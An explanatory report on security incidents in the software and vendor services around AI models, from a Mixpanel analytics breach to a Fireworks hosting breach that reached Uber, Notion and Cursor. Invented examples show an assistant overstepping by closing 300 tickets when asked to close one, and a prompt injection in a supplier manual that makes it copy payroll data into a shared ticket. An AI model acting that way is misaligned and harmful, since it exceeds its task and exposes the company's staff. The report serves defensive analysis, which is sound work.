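# AI security incidents in orchestration, plug-ins and vendor services

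## What surrounds an AI model in use, and when is that the point of failure?

An AI security incident is an event in which an attack harms a system that contains an AI model, or the people who depend on that system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), following an international standard, defines an attack as any attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access it without permission. The model need not be involved. In 2025, intruders broke into Drift, a chat add-on for company websites, and used its access to read data in the accounts of companies that had installed it. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) presents this as a textbook case.

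Companies rarely use a language model alone. Programs between the employee who types a question and the model that answers it fetch documents, store secrets, carry out actions and keep records, and several firms may run them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use "large language model system" for the whole assembly, including the monitoring tools and human operators. The surrounding components are everything in that assembly except the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its behaviour. David Schwed, an executive at an AI infrastructure company, claims in CyberScoop's *AI security’s ‘Great Wall’ problem* that real incidents "frequently involve the glue" beside the model. Testing that claim requires a map of the components and a rule for deciding which of them failed.

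### One request from start to finish

Suppose a food wholesaler gives its staff an assistant that reads internal documents and files tickets with the maintenance department. A warehouse manager tells the assistant that freezer 12 keeps tripping its alarm and asks it to check the manual and file a repair ticket.

The manager types into a user interface, usually a web page or a panel inside the office chat program. The interface passes on the message, any attached files and the manager's identity. The browser holds a session token, a temporary string it received at login and sends with every request. Someone who copies the token can use the assistant while posing as the manager.

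The next component is the orchestration framework, software that chains model calls, data lookups and tools into a workflow. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) maps a healthcare assistant in which this layer has a planner that lays out the steps, an executor that calls outside services, and a data pipeline that keeps intermediate results. For the freezer request, the framework searches the document store for the manual, then assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the manager's message, the relevant passages and a list of the available tools. It passes all of this on, so the text it sends contains much more information than the manager typed.

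The framework needs permission to search the document store, and it often holds that permission as an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in a user's account on another without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that fetches a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site. Once the customer approves, the printing service receives a token and never learns the password. Previously, customers gave each service their password, so a break-in at any one of them exposed everything the password protected, and customers could not shut out one service without changing the password for all of them. A token has a scope (what it permits) and a lifetime. It may come with a refresh token, which is used to get new tokens when old ones expire, so a short lifetime offers less protection if a thief reaches the place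 where an application stores both.

The prompt then goes to a gateway, software that passes an application's requests to several model providers. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies run on their own servers, lets applications reach more than 100 providers through a single address. Each provider identifies a customer by an API key, a secret string that lets software use a service, and bills the key's owner. Anyone who copies the key can usually spend the owner's money. A gateway is partly meant to keep these keys away from the applications. It stores the real keys and gives each application a "virtual key" with its own budget and list of permitted models.

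This reduces the damage from one carelessly managed application but increases the damage from a break-in at the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, an operator gives the gateway a database login, a master key that can create further keys, and the providers' API keys. A virtual key owned by an administrator can also manage other keys, users and teams unless the operator restricts the functions it may call.

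Operators often supply the master key and the database login as environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it runs. This keeps secrets out of source code, which many people read and copy, but any code running inside the gateway can still read them, including outside libraries. The any-llm *Managed Platform Overview* describes a service that stores provider keys for companies that would rather not look after them, though using it means that one more organisation could expose the keys.

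The hosting provider is the company that runs the model, either the model's developer or a firm that runs other developers' models. It receives the full prompt and keeps the account records it uses to check API keys. Customers may also store data and keys for other services with it. In the freezer case, the model's output is structured text that names a tool, "create ticket", and fills in the fields. The model cannot file anything by itself, so a surrounding component has to read the text and act on it.

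For that, the framework calls a tool server, a service that offers actions or data to an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work towards a goal in several steps). Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common format for exchanges between the two. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application that runs one or more clients, which exchange requests with servers. A server may be a small program on the manager's own laptop or a remote service that another company runs. The server receives the contents of the ticket and holds the credential for the ticketing system, commonly an OAuth token or an API key. The ticketing system checks little besides that credential, so a valid token produces the same result whether a manager, a mistaken model or an intruder triggered the call.

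The ticket number goes back to the model, which writes a reply for the manager. The session leaves what developers call a trace, a stored copy of the prompts, outputs and tool calls that is useful for working out why an assistant gave a bad answer. Traces are a form of telemetry, the records of how people use a product, and many companies send telemetry to an outside monitoring firm using an API key that the firm issues. LiteLLM, for instance, can forward its logs to services such as Langfuse and Datadog.

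Developers can choose how much a trace contains. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a shared standard for telemetry, provides fields for the whole chat history, the standing instructions, and the arguments and results of each tool call. It warns that the chat history is likely to contain sensitive information, and says recording software should leave these fields off unless a user turns them on. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls. But a developer looking for a fault has good reason to turn the fields on, and the monitoring firm may then hold the manager's name, pages of the manual and any password that someone once pasted into the chat. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs that contain secrets among the ordinary ways deployments fail.

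An automated build system turns source code into running software. When a programmer saves a change to the shared code, the system downloads the outside libraries the code needs, runs tests and packages the result. Often it also installs the package on the company's servers or publishes it for others to download. Because no one is there to log in, the system holds its own credentials, typically as environment variables. A library that an attacker has altered can therefore run with access to those credentials. This is one form of supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. The attack can spread, because an attacker who steals publishing credentials can alter the victim's own software and so reach the victim's customers.

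### The counterfactual test

The failure in an incident lay outside the model if the incident would have happened by the same route even had the model behaved perfectly. A perfectly behaved model does what the user and the company legitimately asked, uses tools only for that purpose, and treats text inside documents as information and never as orders. The route must be the same because a determined attacker might have found some other way in, and a test that allowed for every other way would put almost any attack outside the model.

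Three invented cases illustrate the test. In one, a thief tricks an employee of the monitoring firm into revealing a password and downloads the wholesaler's traces. One trace contains an API key that a programmer had pasted into the chat, and the thief uses it to run models at the wholesaler's expense. All of this would happen even if the assistant used a flawless model, so the failure lies outside the model. The case is also realistic. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model, because these are cheaper and more reliable. However, the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had connected models to so many tools.

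In another case the warehouse manager asks the assistant to close one ticket, and the model issues a valid closing command for each of the 300 tickets in the queue. The token had the right scope, because the manager's job includes closing any ticket, and the tool server carried out each command correctly. A perfect model would have closed only one ticket, so the failure is inside the model. No attacker was involved, so Pustozerova and colleagues would class the event under safety (protecting people from the AI system) rather than security (protecting the system from malicious people). A cap on bulk closures would still have limited the damage, so the easiest fix may lie outside the component that failed.

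Suppose a dishonest supplier sends the wholesaler a manual with a hidden instruction to copy the payroll file into a new ticket that suppliers can read, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. A perfect model would have ignored the text, so the answer to the test is no. But the assistant held a token that opened payroll files, which no repair ticket requires, and a narrower token would also have stopped the theft. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a user lends an agent authority and an attacker's content makes the agent use it for the attacker.

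A "no" therefore calls for the reverse question, which is whether the incident would have happened if every surrounding component had been secure and permissions had been no wider than the task required. The 300 tickets would still have been closed, but the payroll file would not have been stolen. The payroll theft is a mixed case, because fixing either the model or its surroundings would have prevented it. Nagaraja and Bahsi account for such cases by drawing each attack as a path of preconditions followed by execution. In one of their small examples, an attacker who wants health records must first gain control of what enters the prompt, either by posing as a user or by intercepting traffic, and only then can inject instructions, so looking for a single cause in such a path would be misleading.

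The test determines only whether better behaviour by the model would have been enough to stop what happened. One can object that no model is perfect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that natural language serves as data, instruction and evidence at once, and that no training guarantees that a model will always tell them apart. An engineer who gives an agent broad authority should therefore expect some injections to succeed, which makes the payroll theft look entirely like an engineering error. That is a fair argument about responsibility, which the test does not assess.

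Describing a failure as "outside the model" means little unless the failed component belongs to the deployment. Otherwise the description would also cover a burglary at an AI company's offices, which shows nothing about AI deployments. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events, avoids a similar confusion by including only events that involve a mechanism specific to AI agents. It also records separately whether an agent acted, was itself the target, or produced output on which a person then acted.

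### Four grades of evidence

Public accounts use the word "incident" both for thefts and for flaws that no criminal ever used. Kumar and colleagues count harm as realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence, and an attack that works against a live product but has no victim remains a demonstration. Four grades of evidence keep such events apart:

1. In a confirmed breach, the victim, the company whose system the intruders entered, or an authority confirms that they got in.
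2. For a vulnerability exploited by attackers, reliable evidence shows real attackers using the flaw, though perhaps no victim has come forward.
3. For a vulnerability disclosed with no known exploitation, the maker or the finder has published the flaw, and nobody has reported an attack that used it.
4. In a researcher's demonstration, someone shows that an attack works, under controlled conditions or with permission.

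The line between the second and third grades needs the most care. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of exploited flaws and explains its criteria in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. The agency requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning for the flaw, studying it and publishing a proof of concept (code that shows how an attack would work) do not qualify. Failed attempts qualify, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract intruders. An entry in the catalogue is therefore good evidence that attackers tried to exploit a flaw, but it does not by itself show that anyone lost data.

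The catalogue also omits breaches that depended only on stolen credentials, however much data they exposed. Every entry must have a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability, and a stolen token does not have one.

"No known exploitation" is the least stable grade, because a flaw can move up overnight when somebody finds evidence of an attack in old logs. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines three states in *Exploitation*: no evidence of use, a public proof of concept or well-known method, and active use by real attackers. A flaw is graded "none" if an adequate search turns up nothing, and that grade applies only to the present. An earlier version of the scale also counted privately attested evidence and widespread hearsay towards the middle state, but the current version does not.

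The grades do not measure severity. A demonstration can expose a flaw in software that thousands of companies run, while a confirmed breach may involve only a list of email addresses. Kumar and colleagues note that the way an event came to light also doesn't establish whether anyone was harmed, since a criminal's attempt can fail and a researcher's test on a live system can harm a bystander.

### Which company was hacked?

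In the case of the stolen traces, the thief broke into the monitoring firm, but the data and the API key belonged to the wholesaler. The hosting provider saw only a burst of requests under a valid key. A headline might well read "AI company hacked" and name the model's developer because readers know that name, although nobody touched the developer's systems. "AI company" could also mean the hosting provider, the gateway's maker or the firm that sold the assistant.

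According to Expert Insights' summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, 48% of confirmed breaches involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier. That figure covers breaches in general and is not a rate for AI systems, but it is a good reason to ask whose system the intruders entered before attributing the failure to the best-known name involved.

Blaming the wrong company can also lead to the wrong fix. If the wholesaler believes that the model's developer lost its data, it may change its password there and stop, while the thief goes on using the key from the trace. The wholesaler needs to find every secret in the traces and cancel each one with the service that issued it. It also shares the blame with the monitoring firm, since it chose to record full conversations and send them there.

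## What did breaches at analytics, monitoring and contracting firms expose?

In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an intruder had copied data about them from Mixpanel, a company that records how people use websites and apps. OpenAI had installed Mixpanel's software on platform.openai.com, the site where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models. The software was not used to run the models, but it sent Mixpanel a record of who visited the site and which browser they used.

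### Mixpanel held descriptions of users

The attack began with a "smishing campaign" (phishing by text message), which Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected on 8 November. eWEEK's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* explains that the senders wanted to trick employees. Mixpanel did not disclose what any employee gave away, but it responded by ending all active sessions, replacing compromised credentials and resetting every employee's password. These steps suggest that the intruder logged in through real accounts rather than exploiting a software flaw.

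OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November as the day Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel may have noticed the messages on one day and the export on the next, though neither company has explained why their dates differ. Employees at an analytics firm routinely download datasets, so an intruder with an employee's login may not have had to get past any other security controls.

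Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it handed over a copy of the affected data. OpenAI published its notice the next day. For each person, the dataset could include:

- the name and email address on the account
- an approximate location (city, state and country)
- the browser and operating system
- the websites that had referred the person to OpenAI's site
- the ID numbers of the user or the user's organisation.

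It contained no conversations, requests to the models, passwords, API keys, session tokens or payment details.

OpenAI at first described the people affected as users of its API, the service through which other companies' software reaches its models. CPO Magazine's *Third-Party Breach Leaks OpenAI’s API User Data* therefore reported that the breach did not affect ChatGPT. On 19 December OpenAI amended its notice to add a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the platform site. OpenAI wrote that it had notified these people along with everyone else, so the amendment changed only the public description, which had been wrong for more than three weeks.

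OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, then stopped using the company and began wider security reviews of its other vendors, but these steps could not recover the stolen data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that other customers were also affected, although Mixpanel said only that it was a "limited number" and gave no technical details. Both companies confirm the theft, so this is a confirmed breach. It also passes the counterfactual test, because a perfect model would not have prevented the theft.

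### What the data is worth to a phisher

Everyone in the Mixpanel dataset had dealt with OpenAI, so a phisher would not have to guess which company each recipient deals with. Having to guess makes a random list of email addresses much less useful. Many people in the dataset presumably managed API access for an employer, and people in that position can often create API keys, so deceiving one of them could let a thief run models at the employer's expense.

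The remaining fields make a forged message more convincing. Genuine security alerts often mention the city and browser of a recent login, and a forger with this data could include the right ones. Outsiders don't usually know an organisation's ID, so a recipient who confirms that it is correct may take it as proof that OpenAI sent the message.

To gain access, a thief with this data still needs the recipient to hand over a password or key. OpenAI therefore reminded users that it never asks for these by email, text or chat, and recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password. It saw no need for anyone to change passwords or keys, since the thief had none. OpenAI also reported no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems, but this is only mildly reassuring because phishing victims rarely learn where the sender got their address.

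Mixpanel said an intruder targeted its staff, which no check of OpenAI's settings would have caught. Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, told CPO Magazine that risks can also come from "default settings, copy-paste code, and silent misconfigurations". In this case, the amount of data OpenAI sent to Mixpanel mattered. A company can usually learn which pages of its site confuse people without giving the analytics firm their names and email addresses.

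### Braintrust held working keys

Braintrust sells tools for evaluating AI products and monitoring them in use. To run an evaluation, such a platform sends test prompts to the customer's chosen model and scores the answers. This requires an API key for the model provider, so Braintrust's customers stored keys with the company.

On 4 May 2026 Braintrust received a report of suspicious behaviour and discovered that intruders had entered one of its accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the company believes this account probably gave them access to customers' keys. Braintrust locked the account, restricted access to related systems and replaced its internal secrets. The next day it emailed customers instructions and a list of signs of the attack to look for in their records.

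Braintrust knew of one affected customer, and three others reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. One would expect such spikes from LLMjacking, the use or resale of access to AI models with stolen credentials, but nobody has publicly shown that the intruders caused these three. Usage also jumps for innocent reasons, and customers who had just been warned would have been looking for anything odd.

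Braintrust told customers to delete or revoke the stored keys, enter new ones, and check the timestamps to confirm the change. Revoking the old keys was the most important step, because the stolen copies would have kept working if customers had only replaced the keys on Braintrust's settings page.

Braintrust and the press disagreed about whether to call the incident a breach. Braintrust acknowledged "unauthorized access to one of our AWS accounts" in a notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. TechCrunch headlined its story *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*, but Braintrust spokesperson Martin Bergman told the publication that "there is no evidence of a breach at this time" and that the company had emailed customers out of caution.

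Bergman may have been using "breach" in the narrow sense of a proven theft of data, which many companies prefer because privacy laws often attach duties to breaches. But Braintrust's notice confirms that intruders got in, which is enough to call it a confirmed breach. The word made no practical difference to customers, because the owner of a key cannot tell whether a thief has copied it until someone uses it. A key that may have been copied therefore needs the same treatment as a stolen one.

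Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of the security vendor Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that the exposed keys probably belonged to companies such as Box, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. This inference about Braintrust's customers does not establish that anyone took those companies' keys. Blasco also made a more general point that is easier to defend, that every evaluation, monitoring or gateway tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse", where one break-in can give access to accounts at many model providers.

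The user data stolen from Mixpanel can hurt people only if they fall for a deceptive message, but it will stay useful to attackers for years because people seldom change their names and email addresses. A stolen key works immediately, without anyone making a mistake, until its owner cancels it. A vendor that holds keys must therefore warn its customers fast. If the Mixpanel dataset had contained keys, the thief could have used them for the 16 days before OpenAI received its copy. A fast warning helps less when user data is stolen, and the customer's best protection is to have sent the vendor very little.

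### DeepSeek left its own logs open

A company can keep its telemetry away from vendors by storing it in-house, but then it has to secure the data itself. In January 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just attracted worldwide attention, had a log database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public systems.

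The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Visitors also had full control over the database's operations. Wiz warned that an intruder might have been able to extract passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it. The researchers did not test this, because they limited themselves to finding out what the database contained.

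This store combined the dangers of the other two cases and also held the conversations themselves. People type things into a chatbot that no analytics firm would ask for, such as symptoms or draft contracts. The OpenTelemetry standard's advice to keep chat content in a separate store helps only if that store has access controls.

Wiz alerted DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database, and Fortune (2025) reported the exposure that same week. Nobody has reported malicious access, so the case is classed as a weakness with no known exploitation. That classification is uncertain because other people could have found within minutes what Wiz found, and only DeepSeek's connection records could show whether they did. The date of the earliest entry shows how far back the records went but doesn't establish when the database became reachable.

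Wiz concluded that the immediate risks to AI applications come from the infrastructure and tools that support them. The DeepSeek case is a clear example, because no improvement to the R1 model would have prevented it. But Wiz sells security for such infrastructure, and its researchers were searching for exposed servers. That search could not find failures inside a model, so it cannot show whether they are more or less common than failures in infrastructure.

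### How outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model

In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes this restriction as Anthropic's way of managing the risk of misuse. Partners and vendors used the model through controlled environments, so the restriction depended partly on how well those environments kept other people out.

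Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private Discord channel had been using the model regularly. The channel existed to gather information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, the group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the group used this person's access and then guessed the model's location. The group based its guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models.

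Anthropic first said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access reached its core systems or extended beyond that environment. Cal-CSIC's bulletin later recorded that Anthropic had revoked the unauthorised access, which confirms the central claim that such access occurred. The details of how the group located the model still rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

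Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the model's weights. It could use Mythos but had no copy, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but that claim is much harder to verify than a live demonstration. A perfectly behaved model might have refused to help with an attack, but it could not have kept the group out, because the software and staff around the model are responsible for checking who may use it.

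### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

Six months later, a security startup called Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had founded Cathedral only months before. The startup was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outside researchers to test the company's systems and report what they find.

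Cathedral says the AI agents it ran to look for weaknesses took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic bought from outside vendors. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the breach but described it as narrower than claimed. It said the researchers got into a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). These systems held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. Cathedral did not reach users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights.

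Anthropic added that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the route that worked. The failed attempts would also suggest that the vendors' software was easier to break into, though only Anthropic has described them.

The two companies also emphasised different things about the detection. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." The spokesperson added that Anthropic cut off the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The statement does not specify how much activity the monitoring missed, and by then the agents had already found the salary details.

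The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the Washington Post's original reporting more fully in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). According to this summary, Anthropic informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the vendor confirmed a repair. Cathedral argued in its draft report that ordinary flaws in business software were enough to endanger the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat the episode as a warning. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

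The weakness was equally serious whether or not Cathedral broke the rules. Anthropic's best argument is that the agents reached neither code nor weights, and nobody has shown a path to either from the sales and personnel systems. But internal messages about unreleased models would interest a foreign intelligence service even if it got nothing else, and they could help it plan another intrusion, much as leaked knowledge of Anthropic's practices had helped the Discord group find Mythos.

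Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the episode. Anthropic has customers to reassure, and Cathedral sells security tools to companies and to the US government. At least three federal agencies have hired Cathedral. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and took part in its legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's AI, according to a Reuters report that teiss republished.

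Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, has a less direct stake and reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos considered outside applications that connect to a company's systems a hard problem everywhere, but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had already criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software.

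Chowdhary writes that the agents "did not beat the AI" but the purchased software around it. That is accurate, but it reveals little about how secure the AI was, since there is no report that Cathedral's agents attacked Claude. The sales and personnel systems were not part of a Claude deployment either. Under the rule that excludes a burglary at an AI company's offices, this case counts as an attack on an AI company, not a failure in an AI deployment. The user account records are the only borderline item.

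The incident counts as a researcher's demonstration because Cathedral had permission to test, though the companies disagree about whether it kept to the terms. Cathedral notified the vendors whose software it had exploited but withheld their names for security reasons, so other companies that use the same products cannot tell from the public accounts whether their own systems were open to the same attack.

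## How did a breach at one model-hosting company reach Uber, Notion and Cursor?

Fireworks AI is a hosting provider that runs openly available AI models for other companies and helps them train and test their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Intruders entered its systems twice in October 2026. Within six weeks, the ride-hailing company Uber, the document app Notion and the code editor Cursor had each traced a loss of data to Fireworks. Like Braintrust, the evaluation company that stored its customers' API keys, Fireworks held credentials that gave access to other companies' systems, but in this case the public record shows what happened after the theft.

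### Two intrusions in October

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had used them to read environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). An evaluation job may need to call outside services, such as another company's model that grades the answers, so customers supply API keys and tokens in these variables. The job has to read the keys to use them, and an intruder with the hosting provider's own credentials may be able to read them too.

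Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October. At that point it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or live model requests.

The other intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder used this route to reach the machines and run what Fireworks called "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed person who put the loss at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day and saw no successful entry to its customer-facing systems after 25 October, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026).

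Development machines are a common weak point because engineers want them to be easy to use. If Fireworks had kept customer data off its development machines and inaccessible from them, the intrusion would have affected only Fireworks.

On 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks published a much longer list of what the attackers had reached. It included account and billing information, such as addresses, invoices and account balances, though Fireworks stores no payment card numbers. For a limited set of accounts, it also included secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks' October statement may have accurately reflected what the company knew then, since three days is a short time to search a large computing platform's records. But a customer who relied on it would have changed some keys and stopped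 worrying about its own data.

The incomplete models were weights from unfinished training. Attackers can therefore steal part of a model without the model misbehaving. Under the counterfactual test, this theft counts as a failure outside the model, because the storage around it failed.

Published accounts differ on which intrusion exposed which data. The Bloomberg report ties the billing information, secrets, datasets and incomplete models to the misuse of credentials in early October. Greig lists billing records and datasets among the losses from the development machines. Both may be right, but customers can't tell how long a thief has had their data without knowing which date applies.

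### Uber's alerts did not fire

Uber had created a cloud storage area where Fireworks could do its work. On 7 October someone entered it with credentials stolen from Fireworks, opened images of driver's licences and extracted names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers.

The first press reports gave a figure of about 7,870 people, but it covered only three states. *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026) traces the national total of 149,346 to a filing with the Texas authorities on 13 November.

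This theft took place the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and started to contain it. If both dates are correct, the credentials that opened Uber's storage still worked after Fireworks knew that an intruder was using its internal credentials. Perhaps it did not yet know which ones the intruder had. Cancelling all of them at once would have stopped the theft but might have interrupted work for thousands of customers. Warning customers on 6 October would have caused less disruption. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut its connections to the company.

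Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Record. Many alarms are triggered by failed logins or unknown accounts, and a thief with a working credential produces neither. An alarm for unusually large downloads might not have helped much either, because an AI company that processes images can be expected to read them in bulk.

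The network address a request comes from is probably a better signal. Uber could have restricted the credentials to Fireworks' addresses, which would have stopped a thief who had copied them to a computer outside Fireworks. This restriction would not have stopped someone working from inside Fireworks' systems, and the public accounts do not establish where this intruder was.

The credentials had been restricted so that they opened no other Uber systems, which limited the loss to what Uber had put in that storage area. Deleting each image once Fireworks had processed it would have reduced the loss further.

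Reports differ slightly on whose account the thief entered. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as Uber's account with the provider, while CyberSec24 describes it as Uber's own cloud storage account. The difference affects who should have been monitoring the account. Uber's explanation of why its alerts failed suggests Uber was monitoring the storage itself.

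Uber's investigation confirmed on 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal data, but Uber's notice to the people affected is dated 10 November. The notice did not name the provider, which TechCrunch identified as Fireworks. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) records that Uber confirmed this. Uber had found no misuse of the data and offered free credit monitoring.

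### Notion had removed the names but not the secrets

Fireworks ran some of the models in Notion's product and sorted conversations with Notion's AI assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how they use the assistant. The thief obtained transcripts that Notion had sent to Fireworks for Insights. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of workspaces, the separate areas where Notion's customers keep their documents.

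Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates on which the company learned of the theft:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain artificial test data.
- Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November.
- On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data after all.
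- Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted affected customers the next day.

The deletion on 4 November prevented further theft but did not remove the copies the attackers already had. If Fireworks had deleted each batch of transcripts as soon as it had sorted them, there would have been much less to steal.

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing their author or workspace. They also left out the results of tool calls, so a document the assistant looked up would not appear unless someone quoted it in the chat. Both were useful precautions, and a model can classify a conversation as being about scheduling without information about who had it.

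But removing a label leaves in place the names people mention in conversation, including their own and those of their colleagues and employers. It also doesn't protect a password or API key, which a thief can use without knowing who pasted it. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had typed into the assistant. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) says that by 17 November Notion had reported that the exposed data included API keys for other companies' services. Notion could have removed many of these keys by scanning the transcripts with software before sending them.

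Fireworks found no effect on its main service for running models. By default, that service does not store prompts or outputs, which the industry calls zero data retention. This is consistent with the theft of Notion's transcripts if Fireworks held them as a dataset for the sorting work rather than as a record of live requests. A customer told that a provider retains nothing therefore needs to ask which services the promise covers.

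Notion accurately wrote that "this was not a breach of our systems", but it had decided which transcripts to send to the hosting company and how long to leave them there.

### How a key for old records led to a tampered extension

Cursor's editor includes an AI agent that reads and changes a programmer's files. The damage spread further at Cursor than at Uber or Notion because the stolen data contained credentials, which gave access to systems containing more credentials. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how the breach spread.

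Cursor shared data with Fireworks through an online storage area and had given Fireworks an access key for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy data. The key may have been among the secrets in the evaluation jobs, but Cursor does not say where Fireworks kept it. Restricting the key to Fireworks' network addresses could have stopped the attack on Cursor, with the same exception as at Uber. Cursor has since extended such restrictions across its service providers where possible.

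The storage area was read-only, a good and standard precaution that kept the attacker from changing or deleting anything in it but did not prevent copying.

The area held traces of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor was permitted to train models on them. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces in the exposed data. Most of the data was at least nine months old at the time of the attack, and Cursor had kept it for what it calls "historical offline analysis". If Cursor had deleted the traces after Fireworks finished with them, the key would not have exposed any. Companies are reluctant to delete old traces because they can still help train the next model.

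A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Coding agents easily produce such traces because they read configuration files and record command output, either of which may include a key. Less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed this way. That percentage is reassuring for the average customer but a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker may need only one credential that opens the right system.

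Starting with those credentials, the attacker entered several outside software services that Cursor's staff used. Cursor does not explain how credentials for its own tools came to be in the traces. A plausible explanation is that Cursor's programmers use Cursor, so the traces included their sessions. Scanning the traces for secrets before storing them could have stopped the attack at this point. Replacing credentials regularly could also have stopped it, because a password recorded in 2025 would no longer have worked in October 2026.

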